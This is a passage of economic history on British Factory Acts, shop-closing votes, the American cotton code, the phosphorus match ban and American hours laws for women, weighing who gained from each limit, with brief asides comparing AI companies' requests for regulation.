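Senior made the same mistake about longer hours. He claimed that another hour and a half a day would more than double the net profit and require only £2,600 more for cotton and wages. But the mill would spend that sum five times a year, or £13,000, to produce another £15,000 of goods, so its profit would rise by about a fifth.

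Some critics, including The Spectator in 1844, noticed the problem. The magazine pointed out that if the mill spent its £20,000 only once a year, Senior's own figures gave it a profit of £86,000, and it would have to close eight and a half hours earlier to lose all of that profit. The magazine also questioned his assumption that prices would stay the same. It said they might rise by a sixth if every mill shortened its day, and it thought that increase reasonable in exchange for two hours of leisure a day for the workers. The mills' customers would then bear part of the cost, as buyers did under the effort cap described earlier.

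DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls Senior's argument an analytical blunder. He notes that Senior expected the regulation of hours to destroy substantial parts of the British cotton industry, which it did not do. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) found that the workforce at Quarry Bank, a large cotton mill in Cheshire, hardly changed in size between 1849 and 1853. In 1861 the economist William Newmarch called the limit on hours "wholly successful". Sidney Webb quoted this verdict in *The Regulation of the Hours of Labour* and added that several politicians who had fought the Acts later admitted their mistake, although John Bright never did. Webb was campaigning for an eight-hour day and had reason to collect such statements.

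The industry's survival is strong evidence against Senior, but it doesn't show that the owners gained. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay was more hopeful, predicting in 1846 that a country would produce more over a generation if it did not overwork its children. Nobody could test this properly, because the law left no similar British mills working longer hours to compare against.

### Adult men and women

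The Acts never limited men's hours directly. But men in the mills depended on women and children to help them, so when the helpers had to leave at six, the men usually stopped too, which the campaigners had counted on.

Horner asked 10,270 of the men about the shorter day, and 70 percent favoured ten hours even if it meant lower wages. Their answers were not secret, and they gave them to an official who had prosecuted their employers. But the evidence of opposition was weaker, because some workers who had signed petitions against the ten-hour law later said they had done so under threat of dismissal. If Horner's figures are roughly right, most men gained from the limit, while up to three in ten may have preferred the longer day and the extra pay.

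It is uncertain how much pay workers lost. Owners in several towns cut wages by 10 percent in late 1847, soon after the new Act, but a severe slump had begun before the limit took effect. In March 1847 only 92 of Manchester's 179 mills were working full time, and the average mill there ran for seven hours a day, so a limit of ten or eleven hours would not have restricted it. Hutchins and Harrison blame the slump for the wage cuts, and note that employers in Ashton promised to restore the old rates when trade revived.

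Opponents of later laws for women argued that men wanted such limits to take women's jobs. Hutchins and Harrison answered with the inspectors' figures for the textile workforce.

| Percentage of textile workers | 1838 | 1850 | 1856 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men over 18** | 22.8 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| **Boys aged 13 to 18** | 16.1 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| **Women and girls over 13** | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |

Women's share rose slightly, even after the fixed working day made the limit on their hours effective. The mills might have hired still more women without the Acts, but the figures make it unlikely that men replaced them on a large scale. Women mill workers therefore probably gained, although the effect on their weekly earnings is as uncertain as it is for men. By contrast, an 1842 Act banned women from working underground in coal mines, so those who had worked there lost their jobs.

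Between 1838 and 1850, men's share of the textile workforce rose while that of teenage boys fell. The Acts may have contributed by making boys less useful to owners who wanted to run long hours. Korkut Ertürk (2019), in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*, mentions an argument by Anderson and colleagues that adult spinners pressed for limits on child labour to raise their own wages. If they succeeded, part of the men's gain came from excluding children. But many spinners relied on cheap young helpers. An official inquiry found that in seventy Lancashire mills, workers rather than owners employed about half of the under-18s, and the limits on children's hours hurt some of these men.

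### Children

According to the inspectors' returns, the number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. Their share of the workforce halved, from 15.9 to 7.9 percent. The timing suggests the 1833 Act was responsible, because the inspectors began to enforce it only after the 1835 count.

Clark Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, used these returns but argued that the Acts did not cause the long-term decline in child labour. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he concluded that new technology reduced the demand for children's work, while rising incomes made families less willing to supply it. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, likewise found that children's share of the cotton workforce had fallen significantly before the 1833 Act, and attributed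 much of the decline to the growing number of adults with factory experience.

One of the technological changes was the move from water to steam power. Nardinelli estimated that children made up about 21 percent of workers in water-powered mills in 1835 and at most 14 percent in steam-powered ones. But even if every water mill had closed, the overall share would have fallen only from 15.9 to about 14 percent. In Manchester, where steam power dominated, it was still 11 percent. Some other change must explain most of the sudden drop to 7.9 percent, most likely enforcement of the Act. Part of the drop may reflect misreporting, since employers now had a reason to pass younger children off as 13. Nardinelli's explanation is more convincing for the decline over the whole century than for those three years.

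The researchers You and Tertzakian doubt that the number of children fell so sharply. They compared the records of two large cotton businesses with the 1851 census and found that the census had missed about a third of the children at work. After correcting for this, they estimated that the textile industries still employed at least 58,000 children under 13. At one of the businesses, the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9 percent in 1838 to 22 percent in 1841, then fell to 11.5 percent in 1844. However, both businesses were unusually large. The 1851 estimate also relies on a corrected census, which may include children who worked at home, whereas the earlier figures are uncorrected factory returns.

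Children's working hours fell, even if the number of children employed did not. The 1833 inquiry had found that children commonly worked as long as adults. If the 56,000 children employed in 1835 worked twelve hours a day and the 58,000 employed in 1851 worked six and a half, their total working time fell by 44 percent. This reduction is the clearest benefit of the Acts for children who stayed in the mills, though the figure depends on owners having obeyed the law.

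The children's families paid for part of this in lost wages. At Quarry Bank, a child on half-time earned 1s 3d a week, while the lowest full-time wage was 2s 6d. Nardinelli regarded child labour as a sensible response by families to their circumstances, which implies that the limits left some of them worse off. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, questioned whether his economic model suited decisions that sent young children into appalling workplaces. A parent's preference for the wage also does not settle whether the child gained, as Mill recognised when he treated limits on children's hours separately.

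Much less is known about children who left the mills. Some may have gone to school, but others may have moved to trades that the Acts did not cover, where conditions could easily have been worse. In 1844 the prime minister, Robert Peel, told Parliament that girls in some of these trades worked fourteen to eighteen hours a day. The Acts' coverage was low, since textiles employed only about a fifth of all working children aged 8 to 12 in 1851, according to You and Tertzakian's corrected figures.

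### Large mills and small ones

The Acts may also have helped some owners at the expense of others. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), Howard Marvel argued that the 1833 Act benefited large steam-powered mills by raising their rivals' costs. Water mills had to stop when the river was too low or in flood, and they made up the lost time by running longer afterwards. Limits on young workers' hours made this harder. Steam mills had less need to make up time because they could run steadily all year. If the water mills produced less, the steam mills could sell at higher prices.

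The Act let water mills make up some of the time they lost for lack of water. An owner could add three hours a week to the normal limits until he had made up the lost time, but only for six months, so he could recover at most about 78 hours from any one stoppage. A mill that lost 100 hours in a dry summer could not make up the other 22 unless it could run without its young workers.

Ertürk reports Marvel's finding that the strongest resistance to shorter hours came from small, rural and technologically backward producers, who were least able to adjust. Consistent with this, a witness told Parliament before 1833 that Manchester mills generally obeyed the existing law, while mills eight or ten miles away openly broke it. Proper enforcement would have mainly affected the outlying mills. The official inquiry of 1833 also noted that the manufacturers who asked for inspectors were mainly those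 who wanted other mills held to the same hours as their own.

But this evidence shows who expected to lose, not how much they lost. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, describes small mills and water mills as already dying out by 1833, so the Act did not necessarily cause their later closures. Not every water-powered mill suffered, either. Quarry Bank, which had a 100-horsepower waterwheel, installed power looms in 1836 and new spinning machines in 1838, and employed 406 people in 1851.

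Size may have mattered more than the source of power. You and Tertzakian suggest that large mills could better afford the schooling and shift arrangements that the law required for children, and so could keep employing them. Small mills, especially rural ones that relied on water and child labour, probably lost out, and the Act may have made some close sooner. Large steam mills very likely gained ground on them. It is less certain that the large mills also earned more than they would have without the Act. Settling that would require data on prices and profits from before and after enforcement, with the effects of the period's booms and slumps separated out.

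### Did the owners as a class need a limit?

Marx thought that mill owners shared an interest in shorter hours that none of them could pursue alone. Overwork wore workers out early and replacing them was expensive, but employers in general bore that cost, while the owner who imposed a long day kept the profit from it. He compared the owners to speculators who know a crash is coming and hope it will fall on a neighbour. Pottery owners made a similar argument when they petitioned for a legal limit in 1863.

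Ertürk develops this reading into a model of how mill owners could have come to obey the Acts even though the state enforced them poorly. Each owner compares the profit from breaking the law with the expected penalty, and obeying costs him less when more of his rivals obey. A larger expected penalty therefore means that fewer owners have to comply before the rest find it worthwhile to do so. With the figures from the nine-hours example, three-quarters of the other owners must comply before an expected penalty of 1.5 is enough to make an owner obey, but only a quarter must comply if the expected penalty is 2.5.

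Ertürk argues that organised workers provided the extra penalty. A magistrate might let an owner off, but the owner's workers could still retaliate. The large modern mills had the best-organised workers and probably the most to gain from cooperating with them, so they were likely to comply first. An owner who complies does better each time a rival also complies, so he has a reason to want the law enforced on the rest.

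The owners who complained to Horner about relays behaved as this model predicts. But when trade recovered in 1849, relays spread quickly despite an active workers' movement, and only a new law stopped them. Organised workers helped win that law, but the inspectors could enforce it because its wording made violations easy to see. Not all owners came to accept regulation. In 1855, manufacturers formed an association to oppose what they called "mischievous interference" after the inspectors tried to make them fence dangerous machinery.

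Marx's claim that the owners gained as a class is harder to confirm. It is true only if the mills gained more from healthier workers than they lost from shorter hours, and neither Marx nor Ertürk measured this. Owners who already kept shorter hours very probably gained when the law stopped others from undercutting them. For large mills, however, that gain is hard to separate from whatever they gained when smaller competitors closed.

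## Why have employers asked to be restricted?

Employers in some trades asked for limits before any law bound them, whereas most mill owners accepted the Factory Acts only after Parliament had imposed them. Early in 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government to restrict child labour in their own works. British shopkeepers, American cotton manufacturers and match makers later sought or supported limits on themselves. Such requests are good evidence that the firms expected to gain, but they do not show whether the firms expected the gain to come from shared restraint or from the exclusion of rivals.

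### The Staffordshire potters

The firms told the government that starting work so young stunted children's growth, made many prone to consumption and left them ignorant. H. A. Bruce, the minister who introduced the resulting bill in 1864, said in a speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that about 11,000 people under 18 worked in the potteries, 4,500 of them between 8 and 12. He said the children generally worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and up to fourteen under the worst, and that many carried newly moulded clay into drying stoves. In another speech in Hansard, Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords that a doctor had measured 148°F in one of these stoves.

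The petitioners did not think they could end these evils themselves. Marx quotes their statement that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement". They expected only some employers to consent. The 26 firms owned large works, but the district had 180 earthenware and china factories, according to the local history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. An agreement among the petitioners alone would have left employers at most of these factories free to work children for as long as they liked.

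Even a unanimous agreement among the owners might have failed, because adult potters hired many of the children themselves. Some of these potters did little work early in the week and caught up with very long days later, when the children had to stay with them for no extra pay. Owners said they could not stop this without risking unrest and delaying their orders, since the absence of one group of men left the others with nothing to do. A law could bind the workmen as well as the owners, and large numbers of workmen petitioned against it.

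MPs who spoke for the owners asked for a ban on employing children under ten. One of them, the manufacturer Alderman Copeland, would also have limited older children to seven and a half hours a day, but others preferred the rules for coal mines, which allowed full-time work from the age of ten. Those rules required a boy of ten or eleven to have a certificate that he could read and write, but school inspectors reported that this had little effect. The government instead proposed the half-time system of the textile mills, under which children could start at eight but had to spend part of the day at school. A pottery that needed 100 children all day would then need about 200, working in turns. The owners' proposal was stricter for children of eight and nine, but the version based on the mining rules was much cheaper for firms that relied on slightly older children.

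Parliament chose the half-time system in 1864 and phased it in over two and a half years. Owners had called parts of the law impossible to obey, but Marx reported that all of these obstacles were gone within sixteen months. Potteries adopted a new way of preparing liquid clay and built cooler stoves that used less fuel. He also reported that costs did not rise, and that exports in 1865 were worth £138,628 more than the average of the previous three years. The export comparison makes the Act look better than it should, because the American Civil War had disrupted one of the potters' main export markets during those three years. The new stoves are better evidence, because their fuel savings offset some of the cost of complying.

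Marx also argued that the Factory Acts hastened the decline of small masters, who could not afford the equipment needed to make up for shorter hours. In the Potteries this happened slowly, if at all, since many small and medium-sized firms were still competing there at the end of the century. The petitioners therefore probably gained more from limits that also bound their competitors than from the loss of smaller rivals, although confirming this would require records of their profits. The workmen who had hired children for long days are more likely to have lost.

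### British shopkeepers and the two-thirds vote

Shopkeepers competed by staying open late. A grocer who closed at eight lost customers to one who closed at ten, though most families would have bought much the same food either way. In 1842, campaigners in London began pressing shops to close early voluntarily. By 1903, many of the better shops closed at a reasonable hour and gave their assistants a weekly half-holiday, but assistants in the poorest shops still worked eighty to ninety hours a week. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1903), H. H. Asquith, a future prime minister, said the voluntary approach had failed because a single profit-seeking tradesman could defeat all the others in a district who were willing to close.

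Asquith contrasted these shops with co-operative stores, which served similar customers at a profit but rarely worked their staff more than 65 hours a week. This suggests late opening did little to increase total sales. However, customers owned the co-operatives and shared in the profits, which gave them a reason to stay loyal that a private grocer could not offer.

The banker and MP John Lubbock spent two decades seeking a law to make shops close earlier. An Act he promoted in 1886 limited shop workers under 18 to 74 hours a week, but the Commons rejected his broader early-closing bill in 1888, and later bills ran out of time. In 1901 a House of Lords committee heard 86 witnesses and recommended letting town councils regulate closing times. According to Hansard (1904), the Home Secretary later cited the committee's finding that small shopkeepers were as anxious for legislation as larger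 ones.

The Shop Hours Act 1904 let shopkeepers bind one another by local vote. A council had to decide that there was a case for a closing order and make its own inquiries. If two-thirds of the occupiers of the affected shops were in favour, the council could make the order and send it to the Home Office, which laid it before Parliament. If a majority of the occupiers later opposed the order, the council had to apply for its revocation. Hansard (1904) records that some MPs warned the two-thirds rule would hamper the Act.

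Few places used the power. Hansard (1905) shows that by June 1905 only Barnsley and Swansea had made orders, both for barbers and hairdressers. Two years after the Act took effect, a minister reported in Hansard (1907) that England and Wales had 112 orders, covering 9,000 shops and perhaps 15,000 people, out of some 800,000 shop assistants. Ninety-two of the orders applied to a single trade, and 364 local authorities had done nothing. Even these figures overstate the effect, because some orders hardly restricted anyone. One let hairdressers stay open until five minutes to midnight on Saturdays, and in Camberwell the agreed hours were no shorter than before.

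A good number of shopkeepers shared an interest in closing earlier, even in towns where no order was made. In Sunderland, 104 hairdressers signed a petition for an order. In the ballot that followed, 67 voted for it and 25 against, a majority of 73 percent. But the council also counted 29 people who had not voted, according to Hansard (1907), which reduced the share in favour to 55 percent and defeated the order. In Dover, 24 of the 28 hairdressers applied for an order, but the council found no case for one.

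Town boundaries were another obstacle. Salford had to revoke an order because neighbouring Manchester would not adopt one. London had 29 authorities, so a shopkeeper might have to close while a competitor across the street stayed open. Glasgow did much better with a single order for 48 trades, which closed shops at eight on weekdays and ten on Saturdays. The minister had heard that it covered 14,700 shops, more than all the English and Welsh orders combined, though he would not vouch for the number. Hairdressers may have used the Act so often because their customers were local and their businesses were very similar.

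A successful vote did not prove a shared gain either. Suppose that twenty of a town's thirty grocers already close at eight, while the other ten depend on evening trade. The twenty can vote to make the other ten close at eight too, and take their customers without giving up anything. This could have happened, because a trade paper that made inquiries in 175 towns found that some applications came from places where shops had kept shorter hours for years. Those shopkeepers may have wanted to protect an existing practice from a few defectors or to take the defectors' trade, and the vote would look the same either way.

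Sir Frederick Banbury, an opponent of regulation, thought it would probably hurt small shops. He argued that large shops already closed early and that small shopkeepers could compete with them only by staying open late. He complained that the Lords committee had not heard from these shopkeepers, and said that many in his constituency had voted against him because he supported the 1904 Act. His account conflicts with the committee's, but both could be right about different shops. A small draper with regular daytime customers could gain from a common closing time that would ruin a corner shop whose customers came home from work at eight.

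The Act also helped shopkeepers more than the assistants many people had campaigned to help. It controlled when a shop closed to customers but not when its staff could leave, so a shopkeeper could stop losing evening trade to rivals and still keep his assistants at work after closing.

Later rules reached many more shops. Hansard (1924) reports that the Home Secretary had confirmed 1,086 closing and half-holiday orders under the Shops Act 1912, of which only 98 had been wholly revoked. A wartime order set a national closing time in October 1916. The government first chose seven o'clock for most weekdays, but withdrew that order before it took effect, after MPs said it would ruin thousands of small traders. Two days later it substituted eight o'clock for every day except Saturday, according to Hansard (1928). Parliament made a national closing time permanent in 1928. With a national rule,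 shops no longer risked losing customers to competitors across a local boundary who could stay open later, and the extra hour let small traders keep some of their evening business.

### American cotton mills

Cotton manufacturers had already seen a voluntary limit on hours fail in the Lancashire town of Blackburn. When raw cotton became expensive, the town's mills agreed to run shorter hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. Marx reports that the richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the cut in output to expand their business at the expense of smaller ones. The small employers therefore wanted a law, and they urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

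American mills faced a similar problem in the 1920s. They had more machinery than they needed to meet demand, but each mill could lower its cost per yard by adding a night shift. If a mill's machinery and buildings cost $8,400 a week regardless of how long they ran, they cost $153 an hour over a 55-hour week and $80 an hour over a 105-hour week. When many mills ran at night, the extra cloth pushed down prices for all of them.

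The Cotton-Textile Institute, the industry's trade association, tried to limit this competition by agreement. In 1930 it asked mills to run no more than 55 hours a week by day and 50 by night, and then to stop employing women and minors at night from March 1931. Mills with roughly four-fifths of the industry's spindles agreed, but those that stayed out could run their machines longer than those that complied. As the Depression deepened, members had less reason to keep their promises, and by 1932 the agreement was breaking down.

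The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of conduct that became legally binding once the president approved them. It also protected the industries from antitrust prosecution. The cotton textile industry had the first code, which took effect in July 1933. The code banned workers under 16 and set minimum weekly pay of $12 in the South and $13 in the North. It also limited most workers to 40 hours a week and productive machinery to two 40-hour shifts.

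| | Longest week for a worker | Longest week for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary plan of 1930** | 55 hours by day, 50 by night | 105 hours |
| **Code of 1933** | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| **A 40-hour limit for workers alone, with three shifts** | 40 hours | 120 hours |

The last row helps to show the difference between limiting overwork and limiting output. Without the limit on machine hours, a mill could have given every worker a 40-hour week and still run its machines for 120 hours by hiring a third shift. The limit spared people from working through the night, but it mainly held back production. It also affected mills unevenly, because a mill that had run one shift could add a second, while one that had run two long shifts had to cut back. The code's administrators could also control the installation of new machinery, which protected existing mills from newcomers and from one another.

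The 40-hour limit relieved people who had been working 55 hours or more, but it is hard to say how many still were by 1933, because the Depression had already shortened many working weeks. Robert Whaples, an economic historian, gives one series in which the average week in American manufacturing fell from 48.0 hours in 1929 to 34.4 in 1934. For workers on short time, the code's minimum wage probably mattered more than the limit on hours. But it excluded cleaners and outdoor crews, the jobs in which Southern mills employed most of their Black workers.

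The restriction of output was clearer in the summer of 1934, when the authorities cut machine hours by a quarter for twelve weeks as unsold cloth piled up. People working 40 hours a week didn't need this cut to protect them from overwork. A Southern worker on the minimum wage who went from 40 hours to 30 would have earned $9 a week instead of $12. That September, several hundred thousand textile workers went on strike over pay, heavier workloads and union recognition.

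The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes in May 1935. The industry tried to keep the limits by voluntary agreement, but many mills later went back to running longer hours, and some added third shifts. This suggests that the code had constrained the mills and that the owners still could not restrain themselves without a law. It does not show that they had gained from the code overall, because a new tax on raw cotton and the partial economic recovery also affected mill profits in those years.

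### White phosphorus matches

White phosphorus made a cheap match that would strike on almost any surface, but its fumes could destroy the jaws of the people who made it. Shaftesbury told the Lords in 1863 that a surgeon in Vienna had identified the disease around 1845. Of 48 British workplaces an inspector had visited, only 14 were tolerably safe. The 1864 Act that covered the potteries also applied to match factories, and stopped children from eating in the rooms where they worked. Marx reported that the Act led to a dipping machine that kept the fumes away from the workers. But as long as factories used white phosphorus, some workers kept falling ill.

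By the end of the century, French chemists had developed a match that, like the white phosphorus match, struck anywhere, but it used phosphorus sesquisulphide and did not cause the disease. It cost somewhat more to make, so a firm that switched alone risked losing sales to those that did not. If a country banned white phosphorus when others did not, its firms ran the same risk with foreign producers.

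The Berne convention of 1906 dealt with foreign rivals by banning the import and sale of white phosphorus matches as well as their manufacture. Seven European countries signed it, including France, Germany and Italy, and Britain joined soon afterwards. Once Britain's ban took effect, a British factory that changed its process no longer competed at home with cheaper phosphorus matches from abroad. The convention could not protect the factory's sales in countries that had not joined. Japan and Sweden, both large exporters, did not sign, so the ban covered its members' home markets much better than world trade.

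The United States also stayed out. The federal government doubted that it had the power to ban a manufacturing process within the states, and factories in a state that acted alone would have had to compete with those in states without a ban. A 1910 study for the federal Bureau of Labor documented more than a hundred cases of the disease and increased pressure for a national law.

The Diamond Match Company, the largest American producer, owned the American patent on the sesquisulphide match, so a ban would have forced its competitors to buy a licence, find another substitute or close. A royalty would have raised their costs but not Diamond's. Opponents of the bill warned that it would create a monopoly. Diamond first offered to let other makers use the process on equal terms. In January 1911, after President Taft appealed to it, the company gave up the patent.

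Congress then passed a law in 1912 that effectively banned white phosphorus matches by taxing them. From July 1913, makers had to pay two cents per hundred, more than a hundred ordinary matches usually sold for. The law also prohibited imports of white phosphorus matches from the start of 1913 and exports from the start of 1914. It therefore protected American makers from foreign phosphorus matches at home but not in export markets.

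Workers gained most clearly, because the ban removed the cause of their disease. Manufacturers could gain too. They no longer had to choose between a safer process and their market share, and they could pass a small cost increase on to buyers when all their rivals had the same increase. Smaller firms still had to pay for the change, and Diamond was still by far the largest firm, but Diamond could no longer decide who could comply.

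### Which limits left firms free to compete

The match ban and the machine-hours limit both solved a problem that firms could not solve alone, but they left firms with very different choices. Under the match ban, a firm could still sell as many safer matches as it liked, cut its prices or open another factory. The machine-hours limit stopped a cotton mill from running a third shift, even with willing workers and good conditions. The pottery rules were closer to the match ban, because an owner could replace the lost hours of child labour with adults, more children or better equipment. Buyers gave up little under the match ban and the pottery rules, whereas the cotton code was designed to make cloth scarcer.

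A rule that doesn't limit output can still exclude competitors if they have no affordable way to comply. If Diamond had kept its patent and charged a high price to use it, the same ban on the poison could have driven out smaller match makers. Early closing helped shops whose customers would come earlier, and harmed those that survived by serving people who could not. The trade and the closing hour therefore determined whether an order worked mainly as shared restraint or as a cartel, and a two-thirds vote could not show which it was.

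The size of the firms requesting a rule is also not enough to explain why they want it. The owners of large potteries asked for a rule that many small firms survived, and Blackburn's small employers wanted a law to protect them from larger ones. For any such request, including those AI companies now make, it is more useful to ask what the firms would have to change themselves and whether their competitors could make the same change.

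## Did hours limits for American women protect them or shut them out?

When American states limited working hours in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they usually did so only for women. Britain's Factory Acts had also left men out, but men in the mills depended on women's help and generally stopped work when the women did. In many American shops and factories, an employer could hire a man instead. The American laws are therefore the clearest test of whether a rule can help the people it restricts when their competitors are unrestricted, as human workers would be under a rule that bound only AI agents.

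In the four-firm market described earlier, a cap that covered only two firms left those two worse off. Critics of the American laws expected hours limits to hurt women in a similar way. A 1911 *Los Angeles Times* article, quoted in *Protection for Whom?* (Doepke, Foerster and colleagues, 2025), warned that thousands of women would lose their jobs and "be replaced by men upon whom the restriction is not laid".

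### Why the limits covered only women

Campaigners had first sought shorter hours for everyone. New Hampshire and Pennsylvania declared ten hours the legal working day in 1847 and 1848, but both let employers and workers agree on longer days, so the laws had little effect. According to Whaples, the country's first enforceable ten-hour law was a Massachusetts Act of 1874, and it covered only women. Claudia Goldin's *Maximum Hours Legislation and Female Employment in the 1920s* (1986) notes that by 1921 all but four states had passed hours laws, nearly all of them for women alone.

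The Supreme Court made it harder to include men in hours limits. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it struck down a ten-hour limit for bakers for interfering with freedom of contract. Three years later, in *Muller v. Oregon*, it upheld a limit for women. The lawyer Louis Brandeis had given the court evidence that long hours damaged health, and argued that the health of future mothers was a public concern. So people who wanted a shorter day for all workers had a practical reason to start with women.

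### How far did women's hours fall?

The 1919 census of manufactures gave each state's average scheduled working week for men and women combined, so Elisabeth Landes, an economist who published the first modern study of these laws in 1980, had to infer their effect on women. A law that shortened only women's hours should have lowered the average most in states where women made up a large share of the workforce. On this basis, Landes estimated that the laws cut women's scheduled hours by about 8 a week, or 15 percent of the average week.

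Goldin showed that the estimate depended on assuming that men's hours had not changed. Women were only 12.3 percent of manufacturing workers in the average state. If a law shortened the average week across men and women by 1.3 hours, women's hours must have fallen by 1.3/0.123, or more than ten hours, if men's stayed the same, but by only 1.3 hours if everyone's fell equally.

The general equation is

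*H* = *H*ₘ + (*H*𝒻 − *H*ₘ)*a* + *D*[*b*ₘ + (*b*𝒻 − *b*ₘ)*a*].

Here *H* is a state's average workweek, *H*ₘ and *H*𝒻 are men's and women's workweeks without a law, and *a* is women's share of the workforce. *D* is 1 in a state that had a law by 1914 and 0 elsewhere. *b*ₘ and *b*𝒻 are the changes in men's and women's hours associated with the law. Landes set *b*ₘ to zero because the laws did not apply to men. Goldin also estimated the equation without that restriction. Both economists controlled for whether a state was in the South and how urban it was.

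| Assumption | Change in men's weekly hours | Change in women's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Only women's hours change (Landes)** | 0 | −8 |
| **Only women's hours change (Goldin's data)** | 0 | −10.5 |
| **Both change equally (Goldin)** | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| **Each can change separately (Goldin)** | −2.2 | +3.3 |

The gap between the sexes in the last row has a very wide margin of error, so the row neither shows that women's hours rose nor rules out Landes's figure. State averages contain too little information to separate the two effects reliably.

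Foundries provide a better check because they employed hardly any women, so a limit on women's hours could not have directly shortened the hours of the men there. Goldin found that the foundry week was still 1.3 to 1.8 hours shorter in states with hours laws for women, although only the higher estimate was statistically significant. Whatever set these states apart evidently affected men too, so Landes's assumption is hard to defend.

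Goldin concluded that the laws were largely a symptom of a wider demand for shorter hours. Legislators were more willing to restrict women's hours, while men won shorter hours through strikes and bargaining when labour was scarce during the First World War. In industries such as lumber and foundries, men's hours fell most between 1914 and 1919 in states with strict limits for women. On Goldin's figures, the men's week fell by about 3.2 hours more in a state with a 54-hour limit for women than in one with no limit. Whaples likewise found that state laws had little effect on average hours across cities once he allowed for other influences. He attributed about half of the wartime fall in hours to rising wages. In the published version of her study, *Maximum Hours Legislation and Female Employment* (1988), Goldin still could not say exactly how hours had fallen for everyone.

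If men's hours fell about as much as women's, the laws disadvantaged women much less than their wording suggests. An employer would have had little reason to replace a woman limited to 54 hours a week with a man who would work no more than that.

### Did men take women's jobs?

Landes also concluded that the laws reduced women's share of manufacturing jobs. She measured how restrictive a law was by the share of a state's manufacturing workers whose scheduled hours in 1909 exceeded the limit in force in 1914. She estimated that a law affecting every worker would have lowered women's share of jobs by 2.5 percentage points. Most of the loss fell on immigrant women and the daughters of immigrants, which suggested that native-born men had supported the laws to keep these women out.

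Goldin traced this result to a calculation error. Landes had treated each state's weekly limit as six times its daily limit, so a law that allowed ten hours a day but only 55 a week counted as a 60-hour limit. Eleven states, about a quarter of the sample, had weekly limits stricter than this method implied. When Goldin corrected them, the estimated effect on women's share changed from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.5. The margin of error still allows for a fall of about 2 points under a law that affected everyone, but the average law affected only about a third of workers, so even then the fall would have been less than one point.

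One of Goldin's own estimates suggests that hours laws may have shut some women out of work. In states that passed their first hours law between 1905 and 1914, the American-born daughters of immigrants had a share of manufacturing jobs 1.2 percentage points lower than otherwise expected, a large difference for a group that held only 3.6 percent of these jobs on average. Goldin gave more weight to the measure of how many workers a law affected, which showed no such loss. That measure is better, but these women are still the group most likely to have lost work.

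In shops, women's share of sales jobs was higher where the laws were more restrictive. A law that affected every worker was associated with an increase of 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 33 percent. This evidence is limited because the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance and Goldin had to use factory hours in place of shop hours.

Goldin's explanation was that a shorter day made it easier for women with housework to take a job. Surveys by the federal Women's Bureau in the 1920s showed that women often worked less than their schedules required, mainly by missing whole days. In South Carolina, women were scheduled for 54.6 hours a week but worked 44.9, and averaged four and a half days. Some of these absences were not a choice, because cotton mills sometimes closed for part of the week.

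Comparisons between cities also support this explanation, since more married women had jobs where the working week was shorter. Goldin calculated that the fall in hours between 1920 and 1940 could account for almost half of the rise in married women's employment. But men's hours also fell in those years, so this is evidence that women benefited from a shorter day for everyone, not from a limit on women alone.

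### Why did voters support the laws?

The effect of a law on women is a separate question from why voters wanted it. Doepke and colleagues argue that the main reason was men's wish to avoid competition from women. In their model, unskilled men and women do the same jobs in factories and services, and both work alongside skilled men. Output is

*AS*^(1−*δ*)(*U* + *ξφF*)^*δ*,

where *S*, *U* and *F* are the numbers of skilled men, unskilled men and women, and *A* is the overall level of productivity. The exponent *δ* governs how much unskilled labour contributes to output, and *φ* is a woman's productivity compared with an unskilled man's. Without a protective law *ξ* is 1, and with one it is lower, because the law reduces the work that each woman can supply. Unskilled labour then becomes scarcer and its hourly wage rises.

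The table gives an invented example with 50 skilled men, 60 unskilled men and 60 women. In this example, women are two-thirds as productive as unskilled men, *δ* is one-half, and the price of the goods stays the same. The limit cuts a worker's hours by a quarter, far more than the real laws did.

| Pay of each household | No limit | Limit on women only | Same limit on women and unskilled men |
|---|---|---|---|
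| **Unskilled man, sole earner** | 100.0 | 105.4 | 86.6 |
| **Single woman** | 66.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| **Unskilled man and working wife** | 166.7 | 158.1 | 144.3 |
| **Skilled man, sole earner** | 200.0 | 189.7 | 173.2 |

In the model, limiting women's hours raises income only for single unskilled men and for couples in which an unskilled husband is the only earner. If the wife also works, the couple loses more from her lower pay than it gains from his higher pay. Skilled men lose because they have less unskilled labour to work with. Farm families lose too, because factory goods become more expensive relative to what they sell.

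In the last column, the same limit also binds unskilled men. Hourly pay then rises by 15 percent instead of 5, and a woman's total pay falls by 13 percent instead of 21, while her extra free time stays the same. But the men now lose pay too, so they will prefer the women-only limit unless they value the free time enough.

Doepke and colleagues used census records to count the voters in each kind of household. The two kinds that gain from the laws became a majority in 1910, just as the laws began to spread rapidly. Opponents regained a substantial majority only in the 1960s, when civil rights law ended the limits. In the model, the move from farming to industry created the majority in favor, and the growing number of married women with jobs ended it. Votes for women made less difference. The model predicts majority support from 1930 to 1960 even if women had been able to vote from 1870, because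 wives without jobs shared their husbands' interest in the limits.

Many other things changed between 1910 and 1960, so the national timing alone is weak evidence. The researchers also compared states, controlling for lasting differences between them and for nationwide changes. When the predicted share of supporters was 10 points higher, the chance that a state had any protective law for women was about 11 points higher, and the chance was about 5 points higher for hours limits and for night-work bans. Minimum wages for women showed the opposite pattern, so the theory does not explain all the laws equally well.

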